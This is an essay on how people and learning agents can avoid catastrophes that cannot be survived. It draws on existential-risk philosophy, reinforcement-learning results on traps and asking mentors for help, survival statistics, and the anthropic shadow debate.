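# Learning to avoid catastrophe when failure cannot be survived

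## Why a terminal failure teaches nothing to those it ends

People and institutions learn much of what they know about safety from failure. When a way of doing things goes wrong, the people responsible change it before the next attempt. This works only if the learner survives the failure. Humanity could not learn this way from its own extinction, or from any disaster from which it could never recover. A central problem in the study of existential risk, a field that took shape in the early 2000s, is how to become safe against such events without first suffering one. Older work on dangerous technologies and on animal learning is also relevant.

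The best-known definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. It is a risk whose bad outcome would either annihilate the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom classified risks by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). People can recover from an endurable harm or find ways to cope with it, while a terminal harm annihilates its victims or cripples them irreversibly. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and existential risks are global and terminal. A terminal failure, at any scale, is therefore one after which the learner, whether a person, a people or a species, no longer exists or can never recover.

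### The loop and the step that goes missing

First-order learning means getting better at a task by trying, erring and correcting the error. Its simplest form is the psychologist Edward Thorndike's "law of effect" of 1905, by which an animal repeats what succeeds and abandons what does not. *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2018), adds a requirement that is important for terminal failure. Learning must lastingly change the animal's dispositions, so that it acts differently the next time a similar situation comes up. An animal that only pulls back from a shock has reacted but not learned. This kind of learning therefore requires a trial, a signal that something went wrong, a correction, and another trial in which the correction takes effect.

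If an airliner crashes because a part cracked, killing everyone on board, investigators can recover the recorders and the wreckage and find the crack. The manufacturer can then redesign the part, the regulator can order every operator to replace it, and later flights of that type will be a little safer. The crew may have had a few seconds of very clear evidence that something was wrong, but nobody on board survived to use it, so the corrections must come from people who were not on the aircraft.

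When a war or the release of a pathogen causes extinction, the trial still takes place, and it may even produce a good signal. If the catastrophe took months, scientists might work out exactly what had gone wrong and write it down. But a terminal failure removes the correction and the later trial in which it would be used. A sudden one removes the signal as well. So it is slightly too strong to claim that the victims could not understand their mistake, since they might understand it perfectly but have no further decision to apply that understanding to.

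In the same 2002 paper, Bostrom concluded that a reactive approach of seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from experience is unworkable for existential risks because "there is no opportunity to learn from errors". He wanted a proactive approach instead, which takes foresight about new types of threat and a willingness to act decisively against them and bear the moral and economic costs. He also worried about the habits people would bring to this task, because trial and error had shaped human attitudes to risk through hazards that humanity as a whole survived, such as poisonous foods, car accidents, influenza and the world wars. James Burton's *Thinking with Whitehead about Existential Risk* extends this worry to the habits of learning that people form over many small errors.

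Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, wrote that the proactive approach requires people to anticipate the danger, win support for action against a harm that is still hypothetical, and get the precautions "sufficiently right the first time". He thought few institutions could do this consistently. He expected poor imitations of it to backfire and thought they might even increase existential risk, since governments could use speculative threats to excuse aggression or restrict civil liberties. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, treat the danger of exceptional preventive measures as one of the field's unsolved problems. There is good reason to share this concern, because precautions also provide poor feedback. When a government takes an expensive measure and nothing happens, the measure may have worked, or the danger may never have existed.

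Political scientists had reached part of this conclusion earlier, from more ordinary hazards. Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, studied how the United States handled toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering research, threats to the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect. They regarded trial and error as a necessary part of any complex decision, because nobody can foresee enough at the start to avoid mistakes. Environmental hazards, they argued, interfere with it at several points:

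- A single policy can put billions of people at risk, so waiting for errors to show up is an unpromising strategy.
- Some damage is partly or wholly irreversible. A contaminated aquifer can take centuries to regenerate.
- The signal can be very slow. Persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took some twenty-five years to accumulate, and evidence against lead and asbestos took longer.
- There can be too many possible errors to watch. American industry was then using more than sixty thousand chemicals.

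The four features Morone and Woodhouse describe weaken the loop by degrees. Twenty-five years is a long time to wait for evidence about a pesticide, but people were still around to act on it. Morone and Woodhouse also found, to their own surprise, that the American record up to then contained no catastrophe. They attributed this partly to regulators testing for harm where they could instead of waiting for experience to reveal it. A terminal failure is the extreme case, in which the harm is completely irreversible and the people who would have learned from it are among its victims.

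### Four situations that are easy to confuse

The phrase "no opportunity to learn from failure" can refer to at least four different obstacles: no one survives, people survive but the loss is permanent, the event has never happened, or the event is too rare to give a useful sample. Burton attributes Bostrom's claim to the third, noting that nobody has ever experienced or witnessed an existential catastrophe. But nobody had witnessed a nuclear reactor accident before the first one either, and engineers learned from it.

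Learning from a failure is impossible only when no one survives it. *Calamity Theory*, a book critical of Bostrom, treats this as a problem with his definition. According to its first chapter, *Endgame Philosophy*, the definition is so demanding that no one could verify that an event meets it until everyone is gone and "no one is left to measure it". The objection has some force, because researchers can never check the concept against an observed case. But extinction would in fact leave no one to measure it, and Bostrom's argument depends on this.

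A loss can be permanent even when people survive it. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives the examples of a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves a small population at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never re-emerging, and an oppressive regime that takes control of the whole world for good. The survivors could know what had happened, teach it to their children and go on correcting their mistakes in farming or medicine, but they could not use the lesson to get back what they had lost. Greaves points out that someone judging a totalitarian takeover shortly after it happened could not be certain that it was permanent. Survivors would never learn for sure that their loss was permanent, so they would have reason to keep trying to recover.

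Bostrom's "recurrent collapse" scenario, in which civilisation falls and rebuilds in a never-ending cycle, is far from extinction. Each collapse leaves survivors with evidence of what went wrong and another chance to correct it, but they fail every time. Bostrom notes that the scenario seems to require a special kind of cause, strong enough to destroy global civilisation, too weak to kill everyone, and able to return at each rebuilding whatever the starting conditions. Nothing about the cycle itself rules out that some survivors would eventually learn to avoid another collapse.

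Cremer and Kemp object to grouping extinction with lost potential. They note that Bostrom's definition covers both near-term extinction by nuclear war and a future in which people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. They expect many people to find it unintuitive to equate the two. Whatever one thinks of the ethics, the outcomes differ greatly for a learner, because extinction ends trial and error, which could continue for a billion years in the sustainable future.

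The lack of a precedent only means that there has not yet been a failure to learn from. Before 1979 the American nuclear industry had never had an accident as bad as the one at Three Mile Island, which exposed faults in management, maintenance, operation and design. According to Morone and Woodhouse, residents within fifty miles received on average less than 1 percent of their yearly background dose of radiation, so many people survived to study the faults. Novelty prevents learning altogether only when nobody survives the first case, which is then also the last. Bostrom worries about some new technologies because their risks combine novelty with the absence of survivors, and he describes these risks as threats humanity has "no track record of surviving".

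Rarity is a milder problem still. Large asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions are too infrequent for anyone to learn about them by living through several, but researchers can partly make up for the missing data with other evidence. Bostrom uses the observed distribution of impacts, together with scientific models, to estimate that the chance of extinction from natural causes within a century or so is extremely small. An impact large enough to kill everyone would also belong under "no one survives".

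It can also be hard to tell in advance whether a risk is endurable or terminal. Bostrom listed the thinning of the ozone layer as a global but endurable risk. Burton replies that one can say so only in hindsight. He argues that if nobody had noticed the ozone hole in the 1980s, or if the Montreal Protocol (the treaty against ozone-depleting chemicals) had failed, ozone loss might have ended in an existential catastrophe. That is a large claim, and Burton does not show that ozone loss could have gone that far. His point about process still seems right, and it limits Bostrom's claim somewhat. Nobody can learn from a completed terminal failure, but a slow disaster first passes through stages that people survive, and they may be able to learn from those stages if they recognize the signs in time. A sudden disaster may have few or no such stages.

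The sociologist Steve Fuller doubts that failures of this kind deserve so much attention. In a 2015 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he argued that a disaster is much more likely to kill a substantial part of humanity than everybody. Writing for the IEET again in 2016, he went further and argued that people are not powerful enough to build a weapon that would annihilate humanity, nor so weak that they could not recover from their errors. If he is right, someone will always be left to correct the error. But his argument addresses only how likely a terminal failure is, not what its consequences would be. Any evidence that humanity can recover must also come from failures that people did recover from.

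### How a population learns from its dead

Fatal errors teach all the time. The philosopher Daniel Dennett arranged creatures in a tower according to how they adapt, in a scheme that Godfrey-Smith reviews. Darwinian creatures, on the ground floor, adapt only through mutation and natural selection over generations. Skinnerian creatures, above them, also learn by trial and error within a lifetime.

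Suppose a poisonous berry grows in a forest. Animals that inherit a taste for it eat it and die, while animals that inherit a distaste for it live and breed. After enough generations, nearly every animal in the forest avoids the berry because the makeup of the population has changed, though no single animal has learned anything. Dennett (1974) pointed out that the law of effect closely resembles this process. An animal starts with a large and fairly arbitrary set of stimulus-response pairings, rewards make the useful ones recur, and the rest drop out. The animal outlives its failed habits and carries the correction forward, as a population does when it outlives the animals that ate the berry.

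Industries work in a similar way to natural selection, but faster and deliberately. After the crash of the airliner with the cracked part, the other aircraft of that type are the surviving population, and investigators work out what to fix in them. This process depends on two conditions. The failures must come separately, since a flaw that brought down every aircraft on the same day would leave no fleet to repair. The survivors must also be able to change, either because they already differ from one another, as the animals do, or because information about the failure reaches them. When both conditions hold, trial and error can be very effective even if single errors are fatal, and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended the method broadly on the basis of its strengths.

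When one nation, people or company ends, others can learn from it, but there is no other humanity to learn from the end of this one. *Endgame Philosophy* criticises this species-wide view for passing over the peoples whose world did end or nearly ended. The chapter cites the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who writes that Indigenous peoples have already endured ecosystem collapse, species loss and forced relocation under colonialism. The criticism does not change the fact that no one else could learn from humanity's end, but it is a useful reminder that a failure is always terminal relative to a particular learner. A genocide is terminal for the people it destroys and leaves others who could learn from it, whether or not they do.

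Only another species could learn from human extinction. Another intelligent species could evolve in the billion or so years that Earth might remain habitable, though Bostrom considers this far from certain, and less likely if the catastrophe also killed the great apes. Such a species might dig up the remains, draw the right conclusion and become safer as a result, but humanity would not benefit.

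Humanity therefore has to learn from something other than the failure itself. People can reason from the record of survival so far and from near-misses, which are events that wholly or partly by chance did not become disasters. They can study what happened to others (vicarious learning) and their own smaller failures. They can sometimes use calculation in place of an experiment too dangerous to run, and they can explore failures without suffering them through thought experiments, scenarios and exercises. They can also try to get better at learning (second-order learning). The upper floors of Dennett's tower contain simple versions of some of these methods. Popperian creatures test an action internally before they risk it, and Gregorian creatures use language and other social tools to draw on what others have found out.

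## What a learner needs when one mistake cannot be undone

Suppose a learner stands in front of two buttons. One supplies food for life and the other kills at once, and nothing about the buttons or their surroundings shows which is which, so the learner cannot work it out by reasoning. Pressing one to find out carries a 50% chance of death. The learner can stay alive by pressing neither, provided there is something else to eat, but then it never learns which button is safe.

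Computer scientists have stated this problem precisely, which helps identify what any substitute for learning from failure must provide. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes a machine that earns one point in every round as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it enters a "trap", a state in which it earns nothing forever, whatever it does. In a second environment, the effects of a and b are swapped. If the machine does not know which environment it is in, no program can guarantee that it will do well in both. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls a similar case the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An untried action might lead to either place, so the learner risks missing Heaven if it ignores the action and entering Hell if it tries it.

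A population could settle the question by losing some of its members, as the animals in the forest did with the poisonous berry, but a single learner with one life cannot, because it would not survive the mistake.

### Why the usual guarantees leave this case out

Researchers usually judge a learning algorithm by its regret, which is the gap between the reward it collects and the reward that the best policy, or rule for choosing actions, would have collected. A good algorithm's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average regret per round falls towards zero, and any single mistake has less and less effect on that average. If a learner loses one point for each mistake, and makes 100 mistakes in its first 10,000 rounds and 1,000 in its first million, its average loss per round falls from 0.01 points to 0.001.

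Averaging losses over many rounds fails when there is a trap. A machine that takes the wrong action in the first round loses a point in every later round too, so the loss from that one mistake grows for as long as the game lasts. According to Kosoy, theorists usually avoid this problem either by assuming that the environment has no traps or by dividing time into episodes and putting the learner back at the start after each one, as in a video game.

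Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues point out a subtler version of the same assumption, in which the learner is compared only with the best that anyone could do from its current position. A learner in Hell then counts as a success, because nothing it could do there would be better. They argue that all these approaches are unsuitable when some errors cannot be undone, because a robotic vehicle cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. Kosoy adds that algorithms with such guarantees for sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring.

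### The price of trying everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that even one very modest-looking aim is dangerous for a learner. The aim is to be "asymptotically optimal", which means that in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, the agent is guaranteed to eventually do as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. An agent can meet this standard despite any early mistake, including falling into a trap.

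The theorem also assumes that no course of action in the real environment brings near-maximal rewards for ever, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption. With this assumption, they prove that any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if the agent eventually stops getting recognisable opportunities to bring it about with any fixed chance of success. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or what they call incapacitated.

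The proof starts with an agent that has tried some course of action ten times and then given it up for good. The agent's history is also consistent with a different environment, in which an eleventh try would bring maximal reward for ever. The guarantee covers that environment too, so the agent cannot stop after ten tries, or after any other number. If it keeps getting the chance to do something, it must do it infinitely often.

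Suppose that one of those things has at least an ε chance of destroying the agent each time the agent tries it. The agent's chance of surviving n tries is then at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. If ε is 1 percent, the agent has at most about a 37 percent chance of surviving a hundred tries and about one chance in 23,000 of surviving a thousand.

The theorem does not specify when the disaster will happen, and it applies only to a learner that insists on eventually doing well in every computable world. People do not insist on this. One of the authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never find out and might be missing out all the time. Cohen and colleagues think similar restraint is reasonable for AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs every computable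 hypothesis and maximises its expected reward. AIXI may at some point decide that further exploration is not worth the risk. To survive, a learner has to leave some questions open or answer them by some means other than trying.

Cohen and colleagues argue that a person or an autopilot with no way of destroying itself must be "incapacitated", having lost much of its ordinary capacity. That seems right, but being incapacitated in this sense is less clearly bad for a civilisation. Most people would call a civilisation safe if it had put the means of its own extinction permanently out of reach.

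### Counting survival and asking for help

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, change what the learner is trying to achieve. The payoff in each round is the chance of getting through that round without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet, where a catastrophe is any irreparable harm. The learner tries to maximise the product of these payoffs:

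μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Here μ₁ is the chance of surviving the first round and T is the number of rounds, so the product is the chance of surviving them all. This objective is much stricter than an average. A learner that runs a 10 percent risk in each of a hundred rounds has about one chance in 38,000 of surviving. If it runs a 1 percent risk in each of ten thousand rounds, its average risk is ten times smaller, but its chance of survival is practically zero. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore require the total extra risk to approach zero as T grows.

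The learner never sees the payoffs. Someone who gets through a dangerous day knows that they survived, but not how likely that was. Instead, the learner can ask a mentor, who has a fixed policy and shows what they would do in the current situation. Regret is now the mentor's chance of survival minus the learner's. The learner must also become self-sufficient, meaning that it asks in an ever smaller share of rounds as T grows.

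Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that a learner that asks its mentor for help in a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero can, in the worst case, be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and the mentor's answer in one section gives no information about the next.

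For example, a learner might face a million rounds, split into ten thousand sections, and be able to ask a thousand questions. At least nine thousand sections never get a question, so the learner has to guess in them and is wrong about half the time. Each wrong action might carry an average risk of death of only one in 40,000, which looks too small to be worth a question, but the learner takes about 450,000 of them, and its chance of surviving them all is less than one in 50,000.

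The result changes if the mentor's policy belongs to a known family that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where no error is fatal. (The technical conditions limit how many different patterns of action the family can produce and, for some families, how far an adversary can choose the exact situations that arise.) For this case Plaut, Zhu and Russell give an algorithm with two parts:

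- The learner keeps a weighted list of policies the mentor might be following. It asks the mentor at random from time to time and shifts weight away from policies that gave the wrong answer. This limits the number of mistakes.
- Before it acts, the learner checks whether the mentor has recommended the same action in a similar enough situation. If not, it asks. This limits how bad any one mistake can be.

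The check on familiarity assumes that similar situations call for similar actions, which is called local generalization. If x is the current situation and x′ is an earlier one, then using the mentor's action for x′ in x can change the chance of survival by at most L times the distance between x and x′, where L is a fixed number.

A later example from Plaut and colleagues shows how much this assumption depends on the measure of distance. Two spots on an X-ray, 3 and 3.1 millimetres across, normally carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped above 3 millimetres, the assumption could fail for a measure based only on size. A good measure would have to treat the two spots as quite different, so it has to reflect where the danger lies before the learner has met it. The learner does not need to know L, but it must recognise unfamiliar situations without error, and the authors accept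 that doing this reliably is still a major open problem.

That later example comes from their 2025 follow-up, in which the learner must collect reward as well as survive. They prove that it can do nearly as well as its mentor in an environment with traps, no resets and infinitely many states, while asking for help in a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero. But that share can shrink very slowly. Over T rounds, the number of questions grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, a million rounds would take about 32,000 questions with n = 1 and about 530,000 with n = 10. The researchers say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

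Kosoy's learner needs to ask far fewer questions but must know more at the start. It begins with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor, one of which must be true. It repeatedly picks a hypothesis according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it has not ruled out. If not, it lets the advisor decide. The advisor never enters a trap, so any action it might take must be safe.

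The advisor must also have at least a small chance of choosing the best long-term action in every state. It need not choose that action often, so the learner can end up doing better than its advisor. A learner that looks a million rounds ahead hands over on the order of thirty decisions, again leaving out constants, which can be large and increase steeply with the number of hypotheses.

Cohen and colleagues propose something similar for much more general environments. Their agent, Mentee, explores only by letting a mentor act, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor and stops deferring. No real machine could run Mentee exactly, because it reasons over every computable environment.

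### Abstaining and safe experiments

A mentor is not always available, so *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) gives the learner a safe alternative instead. In each round, the learner can act, which earns a reward of at most 1 but can cause a loss of any size, or abstain, which earns exactly 0 and teaches it nothing. It knows that acting is beneficial in one familiar kind of situation, and that the reward changes at a limited rate as situations become less familiar.

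Liaw and Plaut prove that some caution is necessary. If situations can be unfamiliar enough, a learner that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. They also prove that caution is sometimes useless. Suppose every situation the learner meets is very far from the familiar one. In one possible world, acting always earns 1. In another, the reward for acting falls steadily with distance from the familiar situation and is disastrous in every situation the learner meets. The two worlds give the same reward in the familiar situation, but the learner is never in it. As with the two buttons, acting even once is ruinous in the second world, while never acting forgoes all the reward in the first.

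The learner makes progress while acting only within a trusted region around what it already knows. It stops acting in any part of that region where it finds evidence of harm. It learns from its own errors, but only from those whose harm it could limit beforehand.

In *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, Saligrama (2026) asks whether safe experiments can supply enough evidence to justify a dangerous step. He defines commitment as the first action that would leave no safe way to continue if some still-plausible account of the world is true. The learner must have all the evidence for that action before taking it, because what it observes afterward comes too late to justify it.

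In his simplest example, a controller runs a device that may be healthy or worn. Stronger commands earn more, but in a worn device they also use up a fixed heat allowance that the controller must never exceed. Noisy sensor readings help the controller tell whether the device is worn, and stronger commands make those readings clearer. But the information gained and the heat used both grow with the square of the command. Weaker commands use the allowance more slowly but also provide information more slowly, so the total evidence the controller can safely collect is the same however long it waits.

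Saligrama requires the chance of any violation over T rounds to stay below 1/T², which is one in a million for a thousand rounds and one in a trillion for a million. The controller needs ever more evidence to meet that standard, but the evidence available doesn't keep growing. It therefore has to go on treating a healthy device as worn, and its losses grow in proportion to time. This conclusion depends on the strict standard. If the tolerance were fixed at, say, 1 percent, the evidence required would also be fixed, and the controller might be able to collect it.

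Braking is a more hopeful case. Braking as hard as possible is safe under every plausible assumption about the vehicle, and it also reveals how well the brakes work. The controller can repeat the test until it knows enough, and its average losses then fall towards zero. This kind of learning requires a single experiment that is safe, informative and repeatable. Being willing to proceed slowly does not guarantee that such an experiment exists for a danger to the whole of humanity.

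### What has to come from outside

In each of these models the learner escapes the problem of the two buttons because it has information that its own fatal errors could not have given it. This information comes in three kinds:

- Prior knowledge. Kosoy's learner has a list of hypotheses that includes the truth. Liaw and Plaut's knows where acting is beneficial and that abstaining is safe, and Saligrama's knows which accounts of the world are plausible and so which experiments are safe under all of them. Prior knowledge can itself come from experience, as with the psychologist Harry Harlow's monkeys, which learned to solve new two-choice problems after a single try, but a wrong choice cost them only a missed treat.
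- A source that already knows. This may be a mentor, an advisor, or anyone else who can indicate a safe action without the learner having to test it.
- A valid measure of similarity. It tells the learner how far it can stretch what it knows, and when it has left familiar ground. Reasoning by analogy needs the same thing.

Most of these learners need more than one kind of help. Plaut, Zhu and Russell's learner needs all three kinds. Their negative result holds even with a perfectly safe mentor and a valid measure of similarity, so the learner must also know in advance that the mentor's policy belongs to a simple family.

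Prior knowledge is also the easiest of the three to overestimate. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, argue that the standard models of learning leave no room for unknown unknowns, possibilities that nobody has listed. They warn that optimising hard against an incomplete list can make a learner more fragile to whatever is missing from it. Their example is the subprime mortgage crisis of 2007, which they attribute partly to models that assumed risky loans would not default together. The theorems above do not protect against this kind of error, and Kosoy's guarantee does not apply if the truth is not among her hypotheses.

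### Who could advise on a danger nobody has faced

Cohen and colleagues say that the mentor for a flying task should be a pilot, and the mentor for surgery should be a surgeon. Pilots and surgeons owe their knowledge largely to people who survived to learn from their predecessors' fatal mistakes, but nobody has that kind of experience of human extinction.

A mentor in the formal sense does not need experience or even understanding. Kosoy's advisor only has to avoid traps and sometimes take the best action. Cohen and colleagues note that a human mentor may avoid some very dangerous sequences of actions because they are complicated and unfamiliar, even if the mentor could not recognise them as dangerous. Established practice could serve as a mentor in the same way, because people who keep doing what their predecessors did will avoid many traps that nobody has identified. But following established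 practice with a new technology can only mean leaving it alone, and an established practice can stop being safe when conditions change.

The learner could also ask experts on related dangers. A virologist can say a good deal about a pathogen that has never existed, and a physicist may be able to calculate what an untried device would do. Their advice is worth having, but they have no experience of the danger itself. The learner is still relying on theory and a judgement of similarity, though the expert's instead of their own. If the danger is new in a way that misleads everyone, the expert will be misled too.

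Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid an application altogether if it has no mentor who is almost always safe. This seems sound advice for a new and optional technology. It is harder to follow when several governments or companies can each deploy the technology, because one that abstains does not stop the others. The advice also assumes that abstaining is safe, which is true by definition in Liaw and Plaut's model. But people who decline to develop a technology that could have protected them from some other danger remain exposed to that danger.

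A learner also has to choose whom to trust. The guarantees from Plaut and his co-authors compare the learner with its mentor, so a learner that perfectly copies a reckless mentor has no regret even though it dies. In most fields, people can tell good advisors from bad ones by how their advice has turned out. When the danger is terminal, a careful advisor and a lucky one can have the same record until the catastrophe, because in both cases everyone has survived so far.

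## What survival so far shows about the danger

A clean record cannot show that someone was careful rather than lucky, but it makes high levels of danger hard to believe. If each of n independent trials has the same chance p of failure, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5 percent. At any higher p, a clean record would have less than a 5 percent chance. For small p, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

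From 1945 to 2026, the world went 81 years without a nuclear war. If each year counts as one trial, the upper bound on the annual probability of nuclear war is about 3.6 percent. Laplace's rule of succession, a common way to make a best guess, adds one to the number of failures and two to the number of trials, then divides the first by the second. With no failures in 81 years, it gives 1/83, or 1.2 percent a year. The rule assumes that every annual probability from 0 to 1 was equally likely before the first trial. The Jeffreys prior, another standard assumption, puts more weight on values near 0 and 1 and gives 0.5/82, or 0.6 percent, so the choice of prior can halve the estimate.

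The record also does little to distinguish small risks from very small ones. At a risk of 1 percent a year, the chance of 81 years without a nuclear war is 44 percent. At 0.1 percent it is 92 percent, and at 0.01 percent it is 99 percent. The record is too short to tell the last two risks apart, although one means a war about every 1,000 years and the other about every 10,000. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the risk is below 0.1 percent a year would take about 3,000 years without a nuclear war. That calculation assumes the risk stays constant, but the number of nuclear powers has changed several times in 81 years.

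### How far a record should move an opinion

Most people who look at a record of survival already have an opinion about the danger. In *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight (2024) imagines someone in October 1962, just after the Cuban missile crisis. This person thinks the crisis had a 25 percent chance of escalating to nuclear war and that each year has a 4 percent chance of another crisis as severe, which gives a 1 percent chance of nuclear war a year. If 62 years then pass without a nuclear war, how far the person should lower that estimate depends on how sure they were of it.

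A prior, which is an opinion held before seeing the new data, works much like an imaginary earlier record. Someone with a broad prior might trust the 1 percent about as much as if they had seen one war in 100 years. Another 62 peaceful years make that one war in 162 years, or 0.62 percent. Someone with a narrow prior might be as confident as if they had seen 40 wars in 4,000 years, and the same 62 years barely lower their figure, to 40 wars in 4,062 years, or 0.985 percent. Dynomight's own curves give similar results, 0.637 percent for the broad prior and 0.986 percent for the narrow one. Dynomight thinks the politics behind a nuclear war are too complicated for anyone to justify the narrow prior, which seems right.

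Dynomight argues that survival is ordinary evidence, though many people feel it is special because those who died could not have observed it. The argument imagines a dinner party at which each guest must fire a revolver at their own head. In one version, every revolver is either fully loaded or empty, so a guest who survives knows that theirs is empty. In the other, every revolver has bullets in half its chambers, and a guest who survives has learned nothing about the next shot. The guests could have died in both versions, so the difference comes from whether they were unsure beforehand how their own revolver was loaded. The same reasoning would apply if they were drawing coloured marbles from bags.

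A person who juggles chainsaws for a few months without an accident and concludes that the hobby is safe is still making a mistake, though an ordinary one. A few months of luck are too little evidence to outweigh the strong reasons to think the hobby is dangerous.

### The argument for an anthropic shadow

Other researchers think the possibility of dying does distort the evidence. An observation selection effect filters evidence because only certain outcomes leave someone to observe them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) apply this idea to natural catastrophes in *Anthropic Shadow*. Nobody can find a catastrophe in their own past that would have left no observers. The anthropic shadow is the set of such catastrophes, and Ćirković and his co-authors argue that it leads scientists to underestimate the danger.

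Their example is a volcanic eruption on the scale of Toba, in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago. Suppose such an eruption has a chance P = 0.5 of happening in any million years, and humanity has a chance Q = 0.1 of surviving one. Now imagine 1,000 planets like Earth over a million years. On 500 of them there is no eruption. On the other 500 there is one, and people survive it on only 50. Observers therefore remain on 550 planets, and only 50 of those, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. In symbols, the expected frequency among survivors is:

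PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

The true chance of 1/2 is 5.5 times the 1/11 that observers would estimate from their own past. This factor depends on how deadly the event is. For rare events it approaches 1/Q, or 10 in this example, where Q is the chance of surviving the event. It grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that if an event would certainly kill everyone, people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

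Ćirković and colleagues expect the bias to affect hazards that could have destroyed humans or their ancestors, that scientists understand poorly, and whose frequency they estimate mainly from traces on Earth. Asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby supernovae and very strong solar flares all meet these criteria to some extent. If an asteroid 100 kilometres across had hit Earth in the last million years, for example, no humans would be alive to find its traces. The bias does not affect telescope searches for asteroids still in orbit, which Ćirković and colleagues accept now matter more than craters for estimating the hazard.

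### Why survival may cancel the shadow

The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the figure of 1 in 11 but argues that no one should multiply an observed frequency by 5.5. The calculation starts with a known chance of eruption and works out what survivors will probably find, whereas scientists know what they have found and want to infer the chance of eruption.

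Thomas imagines a man called Jack, who knows Q and can see from the rocks how many eruptions there have been. Suppose there were k eruptions in n periods and none was fatal. For an eruption chance p, the probability of this outcome is:

C × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × Qᵏ

Here C is the number of ways to arrange k eruptions among n periods. Everything before Qᵏ is the ordinary formula for k heads in n tosses of a biased coin. Qᵏ is the chance of surviving all k eruptions. It doesn't depend on p, so it cancels when Jack compares one value of p with another. He should therefore reason about p exactly as if the eruptions had been harmless, and with a long enough record he should become confident that p is close to the observed frequency.

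To see how this fits with the figure of 5.5, suppose that Q = 0.1, as before, and that Jack's record covers 11 periods of a million years each and contains one eruption. He wants to compare an eruption chance of 1/11 with one of 1/2.

| Chance of an eruption in each period | Chance of surviving all 11 periods | Chance of exactly one eruption, if life survives | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/11 | 39.1% | 9.9% | 3.86% |
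| 1/2 | 0.139% | 38.6% | 0.054% |

If Jack takes survival for granted and looks only at the number of eruptions, the higher chance fits his record about four times better. Ćirković and colleagues noticed this effect. But survival is about 280 times more likely at the lower chance. Together, the evidence favours the lower chance by about 72 to 1, and one harmless eruption in 11 periods would favour the lower chance by exactly the same amount.

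Thomas calls the mistake a form of base-rate neglect, because people who make it update on the number of eruptions but forget how strongly survival had already counted against a high rate. Toby Crisford had argued for the same cancellation in an earlier forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*. He imagines a planet where a catastrophe sometimes turns the sky permanently from blue to green, a harmless change that takes the place of extinction. People under a blue sky will, on average, have had fewer catastrophes than the true rate implies, but they should not correct for this, because a blue sky is also evidence that the rate is low.

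### Whether it matters that Jack could not have seen otherwise

A defender of the anthropic shadow can object that the colour of the sky is a poor comparison, since people could have lived to see a green sky but Jack could not have lived through a fatal eruption. Thomas therefore adds a second observer, Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. She learns everything Jack knows about Earth's eruptions and sees that life there has survived. She would also have seen a fatal eruption if one had happened, so no anthropic shadow affects her, and she should clearly count Earth's survival as evidence of a low rate.

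Thomas argues that Jack should agree with Jill. They know the same history, they know that they both exist, and each knows "I am either Jack or Jill". Jack only has left to learn that he is Jack. Whatever the eruption rate is, he could be either of them, and it is natural to treat the two possibilities as equally likely. Learning that he is Jack therefore gives him no evidence about the eruption rate.

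A familiar example about fishing seems to point the other way. If Sarah's net has six-inch holes, her catch of large fish is no evidence about whether the pond has small ones. Thomas replies that this depends on what Sarah knows about the net. If she knows that someone designed it to catch every fish in this pond, the large holes are good evidence that there are no small fish. She could not have caught a small fish in either case, so the fact that she could not have had different evidence does not determine how much her evidence is worth.

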